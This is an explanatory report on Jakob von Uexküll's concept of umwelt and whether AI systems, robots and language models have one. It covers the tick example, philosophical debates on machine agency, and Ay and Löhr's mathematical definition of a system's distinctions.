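# The umwelt of AI systems: what they perceive, from text tokens to sensor data

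## What did Jakob von Uexküll mean by an umwelt?

An umwelt is the part of its surroundings that an animal can sense and act on, as it appears to the animal. The word is ordinary German for "environment", but the Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave it this narrower meaning in a series of books that began in 1909. The idea has since spread from biology to philosophy, the study of signs and robotics. It is relevant to AI systems because they also receive only certain things in certain forms. A chatbot gets numbered fragments of text, an image model gets small squares of pixels, and a genome model gets a string of letters. Whether any of these systems has an umwelt depends on which of von Uexküll's two uses of the word is meant, because they have very different requirements.

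The best-known statement of the theory is *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), a short book for the general public. In the older English translation, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, von Uexküll opens in a flowering meadow and asks the reader to blow an imaginary soap bubble around each creature and step inside. Inside, many of the meadow's colours vanish, things that belonged together no longer do, and new connections appear.

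The animal's surroundings (*Umgebung*) lie outside the bubble and are the environment as an outside observer describes it. Von Uexküll adds that the observer's description also comes from an umwelt, the human one.

An umwelt also differs from an ecological niche, which is the set of conditions and resources a species needs to persist. Much of a niche never reaches the animal's senses. The number of deer in a forest is part of a tick's niche, for example, but a tick can't perceive that number. An umwelt is also different from a mind. Memory and mood help shape an umwelt, but for the animal it consists of things in the outside world. In *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, the philosopher Tim Elmo Feiten (2022) gives the example of a person perceiving a flower itself, not a sign of it.

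### The tick and the functional circle

An umwelt consists of a perceptual world (*Merkwelt*), which is everything the animal senses, and an effector world (*Wirkwelt*), which is everything it does to things. Von Uexküll held that the two form a single closed unit, and his functional circle describes how they join. Some property of an object excites the animal's sense organs and becomes a perceptual cue. The cue sets off an action, which leaves a mark on the object called the effector cue. Since both cues belong to the same object, acting on it changes what the animal senses next. When an animal eats a berry, for example, it no longer sees the berry, and von Uexküll described this as the effector cue extinguishing the perceptual cue.

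His standard example is a female tick that has mated and needs one meal of blood before she lays her eggs and dies. She has no eyes, and hangs from the tip of a twig. Ziemke and Sharkey (2001), in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, set out what follows as three circles in a row:

1. A mammal passes underneath, and its skin glands give off butyric acid. The smell makes the tick's legs let go, and she drops.
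2. If the drop goes well she hits the animal's coat. Contact with hair now takes over from the smell as the cue, and it makes her move about.
3. Moving about brings her to a bare patch of skin. Its warmth is the third cue, and it makes her bore in and drink.

Each action thus produces the cue for the next one. The tick needs no picture of a mammal for any of this, and Ziemke and Sharkey suggest that "a mammal" may not exist for her at all. She meets a smell, then a texture, then a warm surface, and only an observer knows that one animal carries them all. (Von Uexküll was not quite consistent about the order. When he narrates the tick's life, her sense of temperature tells her on landing whether she has found prey, and touch then leads her to the bare spot.)

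A tick that lands on something cold climbs back to her perch. Uexküll also reports experiments in which ticks bored through artificial membranes and drank any liquid of the right temperature. A distinction in an animal's umwelt is a difference between two states of the world that its senses and actions allow it to detect, so the difference between blood and another warm fluid is not a distinction in the tick's umwelt. Uexküll thought this poverty was an advantage, because responding to so few cues lets the tick act with near certainty, which matters more to her than a rich umwelt.

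An umwelt also includes a sense of time. Von Uexküll put the shortest moment a human can notice at one-eighteenth of a second and supposed that this length differs in other animals. He reported that the Zoological Institute in Rostock had kept ticks alive for eighteen years without food. He guessed that a waiting tick is in a sleep-like state, and that time starts again for her when she smells butyric acid.

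Von Uexküll's three cues cover only the tick's hunt, since she finds her perch by a general sensitivity to light in her skin. Later research has added to the tick's known senses. *Sensing of Volatile Organic Compounds by Haller’s Structure in Ixodidae Tick* (2025) describes a sense organ on the forelegs that detects host odours, carbon dioxide, humidity and changes of temperature. According to *Ticks home in on body heat* (2019), two of the most common ticks in the United States both lie in ambush and actively hunt, using several senses. The three cues are therefore a teaching device, but the circle still holds because it does not depend on how many cues there are.

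### Signs of things, not copies

In von Uexküll's theory, the signal that travels from an animal's skin or eye to its brain does not resemble the stimulus that caused it. The physiologist Johannes Müller had shown in the nineteenth century that the optic nerve produces a sensation of light whether it is excited by light, pressure or an electric current. Von Uexküll generalised this finding in his 1909 book, which *How to make worlds with signs* (Brentari, 2013) identifies as containing the first clear version of his theory of signs. He said that the nerves have a "sign language". The stimulus itself never appears in the nervous system, and the quite different process that replaces it can only signal that something has hit the receptor.

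If signs do not resemble things, the animal must tell things apart by other means. Brentari finds three in von Uexküll's 1909 book. First, different stimuli can travel along different nerve paths. Second, simpler animals can use the strength of a stimulus, reacting to weak and strong versions as if they were different in kind. Third, the spatial pattern of the active nerve fibres can stand for a spatial pattern outside. Von Uexküll adds that the shape of the fibre pattern does not matter, so a triangle of fibres could stand for a circle in the world. He did speak of a mirrored world in the nervous system, but Ziemke and Sharkey note that he meant a "counterworld", not a one-to-one reflection.

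Von Uexküll's argument rules out any resemblance between an animal's signs and the things they stand for, so the animal cannot check a sign by comparing it with the thing. But Brentari goes too far in concluding that stimuli carry no information about the outside world. A triangle of fibres can serve as the sign of a circle only if some other arrangement stands for a square, and signs that change reliably when things change carry information about those changes, whatever the signs look like.

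The finer an animal's signs are, the more detailed its world is. Uexküll cites an experiment by Ernst Heinrich Weber with the two points of a drawing compass. Set a little over a centimetre apart on the nape of the neck, they feel like two points. As the experimenter moves them down the back at the same spacing, they seem to draw together until the subject feels only one. Similarly, each visual element in the eye yields one place, and the animal cannot distinguish anything within that place. A fly has far fewer of these elements than a human, so its world is coarser.

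An object's meaning for an animal depends on how the animal acts on it. In a case that Brentari retells, a hermit crab that has lost the sea anemones from its shell plants a new anemone there for protection. A crab without its shell tries to crawl into the anemone, and a starving crab eats it. The anemone is the same object each time, but its "tone", as von Uexküll called it, changes with what the crab is about to do. So an umwelt depends on the animal's state as well as its sense organs.

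In the last step, the subject projects the signs outward. A person experiences blue as a property of the sky, although the sign for blue arises in the person. This process is unconscious, so the subject's umwelt looks to it like plain reality.

### Two senses of the word

The tick example leaves open whether the tick feels anything. *Mind After Uexküll* (Feiten, 2020) distinguishes two senses of "umwelt" that von Uexküll did not separate. In the functional sense, an umwelt is the set of distinctions that an animal can make and act on. A scientist can work it out from the outside, and one description usually fits a whole species. In the experiential sense, an umwelt is the world as an animal experiences it. Only individuals have experiences, so each animal constructs its own umwelt.

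Von Uexküll could describe the same fact in either sense. The inner ear contains three semicircular canals, set roughly at right angles to one another. In the *Foray*, he uses them to help explain how people orient themselves in three dimensions, and an observer could establish everything he claims there from behaviour and anatomy. In a 1913 book, he builds on Immanuel Kant's argument that the mind supplies space as a form of all its experience, and proposes that the canals are the organ that supplies it.

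Feiten holds that the experiential sense is at the heart of the project and that most later writers have lost it. This view has merit, because von Uexküll devised the concept partly to attack the idea that animals are machines, and the attack has little force if an umwelt is only a list of detectable differences. But his research relied on the functional sense, as he admitted. In the *Foray*, he compares the tick to a gourmet who picks the raisins out of a cake, and says that the biologist does not ask how butyric acid smells to the tick, only registers that it acts as a cue. The membrane experiments would have had the same results with a tick that felt nothing. The theory's account of a felt world rests on an assumption that the tick experiments do not confirm. Tønnessen (2015) states it openly in *Uexküllian phenomenology*, writing that one can assume that a first-person perspective exists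 everywhere in the realm of life.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses "umwelt" only in its functional sense. For him it is an "engineering" concept that does not yet involve consciousness, like the list of situations that the lifts in a skyscraper must distinguish. Feiten accepts that Dennett is entitled to this view but objects that readers will mistake it for von Uexküll's.

He also argues that a functional description, however detailed, cannot account for an umwelt in the experiential sense. Baggs and Chemero treat an umwelt as a subset of the physical world, but they also hold that the physical world has no meaning in itself. Feiten replies that if the whole set contains no meaning, no subset can contain any. This argument is weaker for meaning than for experience. Being edible is a relation between a berry and a gut, so a physical description that covers both can include it. It is much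 harder to see how such a description could include the taste of the berry, a difficulty Thomas Nagel made famous by asking what it is like to be a bat.

### Where the theory is weakest

Because von Uexküll rejected Darwin, he needed another explanation for why a spider's web suits the fly or a flower suits the bee. He proposed that nature follows a plan, which he pictured as a musical score with melodies and counterpoints. Feiten traces the idea to Goethe and to the neovitalism of Hans Driesch, who believed that mechanical causes cannot account for living things. Biologists now explain this fit by natural selection. That changes little in the rest of von Uexküll's theory, because the functional circle works the same way whatever produced it.

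Von Uexküll's rejection of Darwin encouraged a more damaging claim, that every animal, simple or complex, fits its umwelt perfectly. In a changing world, animals fit to varying degrees, and some of von Uexküll's own examples fit poorly. A young bird that imprints on a human, for instance, may later fail to recognise a mate of its own species. Feiten quotes Di Paolo's related warning that talk of harmony leaves out the continual effort living things make to achieve meaning and the precarious conditions in which they do it.

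Von Uexküll's account also risks isolating each creature in its own world. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour and an admirer of von Uexküll, complained in 1948 of "a kind of monadology". In Leibniz's philosophy, monads do not affect one another and stay coordinated only because God arranged it in advance. Han and Sun (2025), in *Reinterpreting Uexküll’s concept of Umwelt*, argue that von Uexküll needed such a pre-established harmony to get his separate worlds to interact. If they are right, a reader who rejects his cosmic plan is left with isolated worlds. Brentari proposes that evolution connects them instead, as a single process that includes all forms of life. That seems enough for the functional sense of umwelt, since the tick's bite becomes an itch in the dog's umwelt because both animals live in the same physical surroundings, and biologists can study both. If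 any isolation remains, it is in what each animal experiences.

Uexküll's politics have also shaped how people read him. He wrote a book that treated the state as an organism, and its 1933 edition described members of foreign races as parasites and praised Hitler. Feiten thinks Uexküll's account of nature has no direct bearing on politics if we refuse to compare states with organisms, but other commentators think the two are inseparable.

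### The vocabulary of AI models

Most of the AI systems in this report are neural networks, programs that turn input numbers into output numbers using millions or billions of adjustable values called weights. Anything such a network senses must reach it as numbers. Engineers call each kind of input a modality. Examples are text, images, sound, DNA sequences and temperature readings. An encoder is the part of a system that turns raw input of one modality into a form the rest of the network can process.

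When the input is text, a program called a tokeniser first cuts it into tokens. A token may be a common word or a piece of a rarer one; a tokeniser might cut "umwelten" into "um", "welt" and "en". Each token has an arbitrary identifying number, which the model uses to look up an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", tend to get similar embeddings.

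Most large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer passes the embeddings through a stack of layers that each revise them. The central step is attention. For each token, the model scores other tokens (in a model that writes text, only the token itself and earlier ones), converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In "the tick fell because it smelled a dog", the embedding at "it" can take in a lot of information from "tick". After many layers, the numbers at each position reflect the surrounding passage as well as the token itself.

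The context window is the stretch of input that a model can process at one time. Text outside the window can affect the output only through any traces training left in the weights.

Language models get most of their training by predicting text. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An automatic procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Models for other modalities often learn in a similar way, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image or a DNA sequence. Developers usually add further training in which the model imitates example answers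 or receives rewards for good results.

Researchers can also record a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it runs. They then train a second, much simpler model, called a probe, to identify some property from those recordings, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the model's internal activity contains the property in a form that a simple calculation can recover. The model may still not use that property. To find out, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes.

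## Can a machine have an umwelt?

Von Uexküll thought a machine could not have an umwelt, although he was writing decades before engineers could train the kind of network just described. Ziemke and Sharkey collect his reasons, several of them from a 1928 book. He argued that a machine follows its builder's rules, which only people can change. It doesn't grow, so it has no past that could shape how it reacts. Workers make the parts of a watch separately and then fit them together, whereas a newt starts as a single cell and forms its organs from the inside outwards. A broken machine needs someone to mend it, while a living thing contains both the rule for its repair and the material to carry it out. Von Uexküll also believed that living tissue has its own energy in addition to physical energy. Biologists have dropped that idea, but his other reasons don't depend on it.

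The claim about rules has held up worst, because nobody writes the rule by which a neural network turns inputs into outputs. Engineers still set the target, since they choose the network's design, the training data and the penalty that training reduces. An automatic procedure then produces the rule, often with results that the engineers can't explain.

A machine's past can also affect how it responds to an object. In one experiment that Ziemke and Sharkey describe, a small wheeled robot had to approach objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. Its sensors detected the boundary line only while the robot was crossing it, so most of the time nothing in its input showed which side it was on. The control network learned to keep track of these crossings by adjusting its own sensor-to-motor connections as the robot moved. The robot could then approach an object in one place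 and avoid the same object in the other, much as the same anemone is protection or food for the hermit crab.

Von Uexküll's point about assembly applies better to robot bodies than to the networks that control them. People still build the body, but a control network can divide into specialised parts during training without a designer planning the division, which is closer to how a newt develops than to how a watch is assembled. His point about repair still holds, since a language model can't restore its own damaged weights and somebody has to load a clean copy. Later critics of machine agency have based much of their case on this difference between organisms and machines.

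### Robots with a perceptual world

Between 1948 and 1950 W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie. Each had a photocell, a touch switch and two motors. Moderate light attracted the tortoises and bright light repelled them. When their batteries ran low, they stopped turning away from the bright lamp in their hutch, where they could recharge. The effect of light on a tortoise depended on its internal state, as the effect of food on an animal depends on hunger.

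AI researchers mostly ignored such machines for the next thirty years and wrote programs that reasoned with symbols. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, returned to simple robots in the mid-1980s. He complained that the symbols in AI programs came from the programmers' introspection. A program might describe a chair as something to sit or stand on, which suits a person, but a wheeled robot can do neither. Ziemke and Sharkey believe that Brooks was the first AI researcher to draw directly on von Uexküll. Brooks borrowed the word *Merkwelt*, meaning perceptual world, and argued that every "robot species" has its own because its sensors differ from those of humans and other robots.

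Brooks built his robots without a central description of their surroundings. Each robot had several modules, each linking certain sensors to certain motors. A light-seeking robot, for example, needs only three modules. The first drives it forward. The second takes over and turns the robot when a distance sensor detects an obstacle, and the third can override the second when a light sensor detects a lamp. Each module resembles one of von Uexküll's functional circles.

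Brooks seems to be right about umwelt in the functional sense. Ziemke and Sharkey imagine a robot with infrared distance sensors in a room with boxes on the floor and pictures on the walls. The boxes and walls belong to its perceptual world as obstacles, but the pictures don't, because its sensors can't pick them out. An observer can work this out from the robot's sensors and behaviour, as with the tick. Brooks also wrote that his robots "experience the world directly", but he explained this as a feedback loop in which their actions directly affect what they sense, which is still a functional claim.

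These early robots were limited because Brooks had chosen their cues for them. Learning partly removed this limitation. In work that Ziemke and Sharkey describe, Husbands and colleagues used artificial evolution to produce controllers that would steer a robot towards a white paper triangle and away from rectangles. In artificial evolution, a program tries out many controllers, copies the most successful ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Here the process, rather than a designer, also selected which parts of the camera image a controller would use, and it often settled on just two pixels. The perceptual world of such a robot contains two brightness readings and the way they change as it moves, although an observer would say that it recognises triangles. It resembles the tick, which responds to a warm membrane as it would to a mammal's skin.

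### Is a closed loop enough?

If an umwelt requires only a loop between sensors and motors, machines have had umwelten for a long time. Emmeche (2001) sets out this view as an argument in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?* The premises are that a felt world requires only a functional circle and that Walter's robot tortoises had one. The conclusion is that the tortoises had an umwelt, and that there was something it was like to be Elmer, one of them.

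Emmeche rejects the conclusion because the same reasoning would apply to the governor on a steam engine. The governor lets in less steam when the engine's wheel speeds up and more when it slows down. This is a closed loop, yet he finds it absurd to suppose that the governor has a felt world. The objection works against the experiential claim but not the functional one. In the functional sense, a governor can have an umwelt just as Dennett's lifts can, though a very poor one that only distinguishes too fast from too slow.

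Emmeche adds the condition that the system must already be an active subject, which for him means a living one. He admits that an opponent could say this only restates the intuition in dispute. He doesn't consider life sufficient, and follows Thure von Uexküll, Jakob's son, in denying a genuine umwelt to single-celled organisms, which have no nervous system. He doubts that a device made of other materials could ever have feelings, but leaves the possibility open.

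Emmeche's better argument is about how anyone could know whether a robot has experiences. People are sure of their own experiences, and they infer that others who resemble them have experiences too. A bird resembles people less, but its brain and the human brain descend from the same ancestral organ, which supports the inference. A robot has neither the resemblance nor the shared ancestry, so the usual reasons for believing in another creature's experience don't apply, however independent its behaviour looks. This shows only that nobody has good grounds for attributing a felt world to a robot. It doesn't establish the stronger conclusion Emmeche wants, that the robot lacks one.

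Emmeche uses the stronger conclusion to question the word "situated", a favourite of Brooks's movement. Roboticists call a robot situated when it responds to its current surroundings instead of to an abstract description. Emmeche calls robots only partly situated, because they don't experience the world they respond to. He also suspects that experience helps to organise animals' movement, and that a machine without it will never move with an animal's grace. He concedes that this is unproven and perhaps unverifiable. A robot as graceful as a cat could count as a refutation or as a robot with experiences, and his theory offers no way to decide which.

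### What a living body adds

Ziemke and Sharkey trace the difference between organisms and robots to the body. They grant that learning robots share a good deal with organisms: the robots' history shapes their reactions, and they use internal signals that their designers didn't choose and often can't interpret. But the robots lack autopoiesis, or self-production, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system, such as a living cell, makes the components that keep it going. A car or a robot isn't autopoietic, because other processes make its parts and its work produces something other than itself.

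Ziemke and Sharkey's best example is a robot that follows the calling song of a male cricket, as a female cricket does. The robot and the female behave alike, but the female finds a mate, while the robot has no needs that its behaviour could meet, so only an observer can say whether it succeeded. Ziemke and Sharkey think this also applies to robots that learn or evolve, because a person starts the process and decides what counts as a good result.

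The example is persuasive, but it does not quite fit the theory. Mating doesn't keep a cricket alive, and the tick's one blood meal goes to her eggs before she dies. If these are needs, they come from natural selection, and no tick ever chose them. An evolved robot differs in that a person set its measure of success. It is hard to see why that history should determine what the robot's world contains now.

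Ziemke and Sharkey also argue that nobody can put autonomy into a system from outside, because development only preserves autonomy that is already there. This describes the robots of 2001 well enough. But it fails as a general principle because, taken strictly, it would mean that the first cells could not have arisen from lifeless matter.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) gives the argument a firmer basis. In a cell, metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold correctly only under the conditions inside the cell. Those conditions depend on a membrane containing transport proteins, which the cell builds from the same materials. Each process needs the others, and the cell falls apart if it stops maintaining them. So even a bacterium has the goal of continuing to exist, which nobody gave it. An algorithm has nothing comparable at stake, because engineers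 can store it, delete it and reload it, and it will perform as before.

Jaeger doesn't think a robot body would help a machine have an umwelt. Engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, the equivalents of software and hardware produce each other, since genes code for the enzymes that read genes. People build the interfaces that connect a robot's sensors and motors to its program, whereas an organism grows its own.

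Jaeger also contrasts small and large worlds, terms he takes from Leonard Savage. In a small world, every possible problem is well defined in advance. In a large one, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism must first work out what is relevant. He places algorithms in small worlds and organisms in large ones.

This contrast fits poorly with von Uexküll's theory. The tick's *surroundings* are large, but her umwelt consists of little more than three cues. A robot's surroundings are just as large, and its sensors also give it scarce and sometimes misleading information. Jaeger would answer that an organism's contact with its surroundings is more immediate, while the robot gets only encoded readings. But von Uexküll held that animals also get only signs, so the remaining question is who built the interface.

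Jaeger concedes that algorithms can simulate self-production and beat people at many well-defined tasks, but he denies that they can compete at tasks that are ambiguous or require common sense. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that language models have passed common-sense tests designed to be especially hard for them and can explain jokes, though with notable limitations. This evidence counts against Jaeger's claim about performance, but it doesn't affect the argument about goals, which doesn't depend on how well a system performs.

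### Language models and the world of text

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles takes nearly the opposite view. A language model can't sense its physical surroundings, but Hayles argues in *Modes of Cognition* that it senses a "conceptual environment" made of the representations it has built from billions of human texts. She proposes five criteria for cognition (sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning) and concludes that language models meet them in a modified form.

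Hayles wants the criteria for cognition to exclude automatic reactions. In 1853, Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. The frogs wiped at the spot with a leg, and when he cut that leg off, they used the other. Hayles classifies this as inflexible and therefore not cognitive. But switching legs looks fairly flexible, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the judgment of whoever applies the criterion.

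The language model fits worst on sensing. A chatbot in use receives the text in its context window. The training texts shaped its weights, but it no longer has access to them, so they resemble the ancestral history of a species more than the meadow in front of an animal. If the conceptual environment consists of representations inside the model, it corresponds to von Uexküll's counterworld, the pattern of signs in the nervous system, rather than to an umwelt, which consists of things that the creature finds outside itself.

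The case for the other criteria is stronger, though parts of it need correcting. As evidence of flexibility, Hayles mentions that a model varies its answer when a user repeats a prompt. Chatbot software produces that variation by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it is weak evidence. Her observation that answers change appropriately with the context is better evidence. For anticipation, she cites studies in which models predicted what a person with a false belief would do. Training is a clear case of learning, but the weights then normally stay fixed, and Hayles says that a model keeps nothing once a session ends. Her evidence comes from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some newer chatbots save notes from earlier conversations, but the model receives these as text in its context window and does not itself change.

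Hayles accepts that language models are not autopoietic (self-producing) and have no emotions, desires or embodied experience, but argues that defining life by self-production overlooks symbiosis, since people supply what computers need. She prefers Sara Walker's definition, which counts as life any object that only evolution and selection can produce. But that definition also includes hammers, so it can't help decide which objects have umwelten.

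Barandiaran and Almendros look for a position between dismissing language models and inflating them. They set three conditions for being an autonomous agent:

- *Individuality*: the system is a product of its own activity.
- *Normativity*: it generates its own norms or goals.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: it is the origin and lasting source of its dealings with its environment.

Language models fail the conditions on individuality and normativity, and partly fail the one on asymmetry. So far this agrees with Jaeger. But Barandiaran and Almendros think "not an agent" is an incomplete answer, and they call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. It can carry out tasks with a built-in purpose without having that purpose itself. For instance, a chatbot can draft a letter of complaint meant to get a refund, although the refund doesn't matter to the chatbot.

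This account suggests that a chatbot's functional circle runs through its user. The chatbot's replies act on the person who reads them, and it then receives that person's next message. A satisfied user stops asking, much as the eaten berry disappears from view. The chatbot needs a person to close the loop at every turn, but an agent that uses tools can close it by running a program and receiving the result. Since one instruction can set off many steps, tool use brings the agent closer to meeting the condition of asymmetry, but not those of individuality or normativity. Sending an email neither rebuilds the model nor gives it a reason of its own to send another.

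The table lists the proposed conditions. Hayles proposes hers for cognition, while Jaeger, as well as Barandiaran and Almendros, propose theirs for agency, so applying them to an umwelt requires a further argument. A functional umwelt requires the closed loop, and an experiential one requires experience. Self-maintenance and needs would explain why some distinctions matter to a creature, but a system can make distinctions and act on them without either.

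| Condition | Who requires it | Chatbot | Tool-using agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Von Uexküll; Brooks; Emmeche, who thinks it insufficient | Partly: a user must reply | Yes, through software | Yes, through its physical surroundings |
| Learned responses | Hayles; Ziemke and Sharkey, as a step towards autonomy | Yes, from training; in use, it adapts only to text in its window | Same as the chatbot | Only if its controller learns |
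| Self-maintenance | Von Uexküll; Ziemke and Sharkey; Jaeger; Barandiaran and Almendros | No | No | No, though some recharge themselves |
| Own needs or goals | Ziemke and Sharkey; Jaeger; Barandiaran and Almendros | No | No: it pursues goals that people set | No: designers or training set its goals |
| Experience | Von Uexküll, in the experiential sense; Emmeche | No accepted test | No accepted test | No accepted test |

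## How can a system's umwelt be defined mathematically?

In the functional sense, an umwelt is a set of distinctions, and mathematicians have a standard way to describe such a set. Ay and Löhr (2015) used it in *The Umwelt of an embodied agent* to define the umwelt of anything that senses and acts, whether an animal, a robot or a program. Their definition covers only the functional sense.

### The loop and its four mechanisms

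Ay and Löhr turn von Uexküll's functional circle into a loop with four parts: the world, the sensors, an internal state and the actuators, which are the system's means of acting. Time advances in steps, and in each step four mechanisms run in order:

1. The sensor mechanism, β, takes the state of the world and produces a reading.
2. The update mechanism, φ, combines the reading with the old internal state to produce a new one.
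3. The policy, π, takes the internal state and produces an action.
4. The world mechanism, α, takes the state of the world and the action and produces the next state of the world.

Any of these mechanisms can involve chance. A smoke alarm might go off with probability 0.95 when there is smoke and 0.01 when there isn't. A rule that gives such probabilities for every possible case is called a Markov kernel, and all four mechanisms have this form. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014), which uses a similar model, stresses that everything an agent knows about the world comes through this closed loop.

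*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes language-model agents using nearly the same loop, in which an agent chooses each new action based on the record of its past actions and observations. The paper also notes that an action can change the world without producing an informative observation, as when an agent deletes a file and gets no message back.

### What the sensors separate

Suppose a system reads a note that says a cup is red or blue. The cup itself is also red or blue, and the note may be wrong. That makes four possible states of the world:

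| State | Note says | Cup is |
|---|---|---|
| RR | red | red |
| RB | red | blue |
| BR | blue | red |
| BB | blue | blue |

An agent built on a language model often can't see the objects it deals with, such as a cup. *Position* (2025) notes that it receives descriptions of objects in tokens instead of sensing the objects, and some information may be lost in the process.

States that give the same reading belong to the same class, so here there are two classes, {RR, RB} and {BR, BB}. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) treats two sensors as equivalent if they sort the states into the same classes. The form of the readings does not matter, so a note in German would serve the system as well as one in English, as long as the system can tell the two German words apart. This agrees with von Uexküll's view that signs need not resemble what they stand for.

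From the classes we can build every yes-or-no question about the world that the system can answer. Each question corresponds to a set of states, those in which the answer is yes. If the system can answer a question, it can also answer the opposite one, and if it can answer two questions, it can answer whether at least one of them is true. A collection of sets that contains the whole world and is closed under these operations is a sigma-algebra. In symbols, if W is the set of all states, a collection F is a sigma-algebra when:

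- W is in F;
- if B is in F, so is its complement, W \ B;
- if B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on are in F, so is their union.

With a finite number of classes, the sigma-algebra consists of every combination of classes, so n classes give 2ⁿ sets. Reading alone gives two classes and therefore four sets, or distinctions: the note reads "red", the note reads "blue", either of these, and neither. The last two are trivial because their answers never vary, but the standard count includes them. None of the four sets corresponds to "the cup is red".

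All of these are sets of *world* states, so the definition places the umwelt outside the system, as von Uexküll did, and does not yet describe what happens inside.

### What actions can reveal

Now the system can either leave things alone or trigger a device that inspects the cup and rewrites the note to match. The system still sees only the note, but if it triggers the device, the next reading depends on the colour of the cup.

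Ay and Löhr capture this with a recursion. It starts with F₀, the sigma-algebra that the sensors generate. Each further round adds the sets of states from which some action leads into a set that the system could already distinguish. Without chance, this is:

F₀ = σ(β)

Fₖ₊₁ = σ(Fₖ together with all sets {w : α(w, a) ∈ B}, for every action a and every B in Fₖ)

Here σ stands for the smallest sigma-algebra that contains whatever is in the brackets, and w is a state of the world. If an action's outcome is random, the added sets group states by the probability that the action leads into B. The rounds continue until no new sets appear, or forever if the world is complicated enough. The result is the smallest sigma-algebra that contains the sets from every round.

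In the cup example, B is "the note says red" and a is rewriting the note. Rewriting leads to a red note from RR and BR, the two states with a red cup, so the first round adds "the cup is red". Combined with "the note says red", this isolates RR, and the other three states can be isolated in the same way. There are now four classes and 2⁴ = 16 distinctions. These cover every subset of the four states, so a second round adds nothing. The system can find out which state it started in by reading the note, rewriting it and reading it again.

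An action that repaints the cup to match the note has a larger effect on the world but leaves the system with its original four distinctions, because the note reads the same afterwards whatever colour the cup was. Under this definition, an action enlarges an umwelt only by affecting later readings, so something can belong to a system's effector world without adding to its distinctions.

Ay and Löhr discuss two limiting cases, a blind actor and a passive observer. A blind actor, whose sensors respond to nothing, has only the two trivial distinctions, however much it changes its surroundings. A passive observer, which senses but can't affect anything, may still distinguish more states than a single sensor reading shows, because the world changes by itself. For example, two equally grey skies count as different states for it if only one of them brings rain.

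A robot can sometimes make up for very poor sensors by moving. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) groups states that give the robot the same sensor reading into classes, then splits these classes until each class and an action together determine the next class. It proves that if one state has a unique reading, then under mild assumptions this process puts every state in its own class. For example, a robot in a corridor of rooms that are identical except that one has a lamp can in principle tell the rooms apart by how it has to move to reach the light.

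### When chance enters

The recursion can overstate what a system can perceive. For example, pressing a button might have different effects in two states of the world. In one, it drops a coin that lands heads or tails with equal probability, and a camera reports the result correctly. In the other, it displays a blank card, and the camera reports heads or tails at random. In both states, the object disappears after one reading.

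An observer who knows the mechanisms can distinguish the two starting states. The recursion also distinguishes them, because a coin showing heads, a coin showing tails and a blank card give different probabilities of the reading "heads". But the system gets "heads" half the time in both cases, so it couldn't tell them apart after any number of trials.

Ay and Löhr therefore propose a second, smaller sigma-algebra as the umwelt. Two states belong to the same class if, for every course of action, each sequence of readings is equally probable from either state. This sigma-algebra reflects the system's own perspective, whereas the larger one reflects an external observer's. In the cup example nothing is random, and both contain sixteen sets.

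They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, the world can be simplified without changing the process inside the system. Suppose the cup may be glass or china, and the material affects neither the note nor the device. An observer now lists eight states, but they still form four classes, and we could drop the material from the description without changing what the system goes through. The number of distinctions depends on the observer's list, and someone who had never thought about the cup's colour would have listed two states.

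The definition is broad in two other ways. It includes distinctions however hard they are to make, so a sensor that outputs "red" 50.1% of the time for one state and 49.9% for another counts as separating them as fully as a perfect sensor does. It also includes every distinction that some course of action would reveal, although a system can follow only one. For example, if one test of a blood sample finds the blood group, another shows whether there is an infection, and each uses up the sample, both distinctions are in the umwelt but nobody can make both on the same sample.

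### Available, but made by nobody

Ay and Löhr caution that their definition implies nothing about experience, so a system with sixteen distinctions need not feel any of them. They add that a distinction may be logically available to a system even if no part of the system makes it.

The second caveat is that the recursion uses the sensors (β) and the world (α) but not the memory (φ) or the policy (π), so a system that never triggers the rewriting device has the same sixteen distinctions as one that does. So does a system that rewrites the note but has already forgotten the first reading, even though it ends up with information about only the colour of the cup and not whether the note was wrong.

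Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, hold a robot's sensors and motors fixed and look for the weakest internal system that can still do a given task. A system that only has to report the cup's colour can forget the first reading, but one that has to report whether the note was wrong must keep it. Ay and Löhr's definition sets the most that a system could distinguish, while this approach sets the least that it must retain to succeed at the task. An actual system may fall anywhere between these limits, or below both if it fails. The mathematics alone doesn't require anything inside the system to be *about* the cup. Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, build a related model that deliberately avoids assigning such content to internal states.

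To find out what a particular AI model does with a distinction, we need to look at its inputs, its internal activity and its output. That gives three tests:

- A distinction is *carried* if it is present in the input that the model actually receives. The cup's colour passes this test once the system has rewritten the note and read it again.
- It is *represented* if someone can recover it from the model's internal activity, usually with a probe.
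- It is *used* if changing it inside the model changes the output accordingly.

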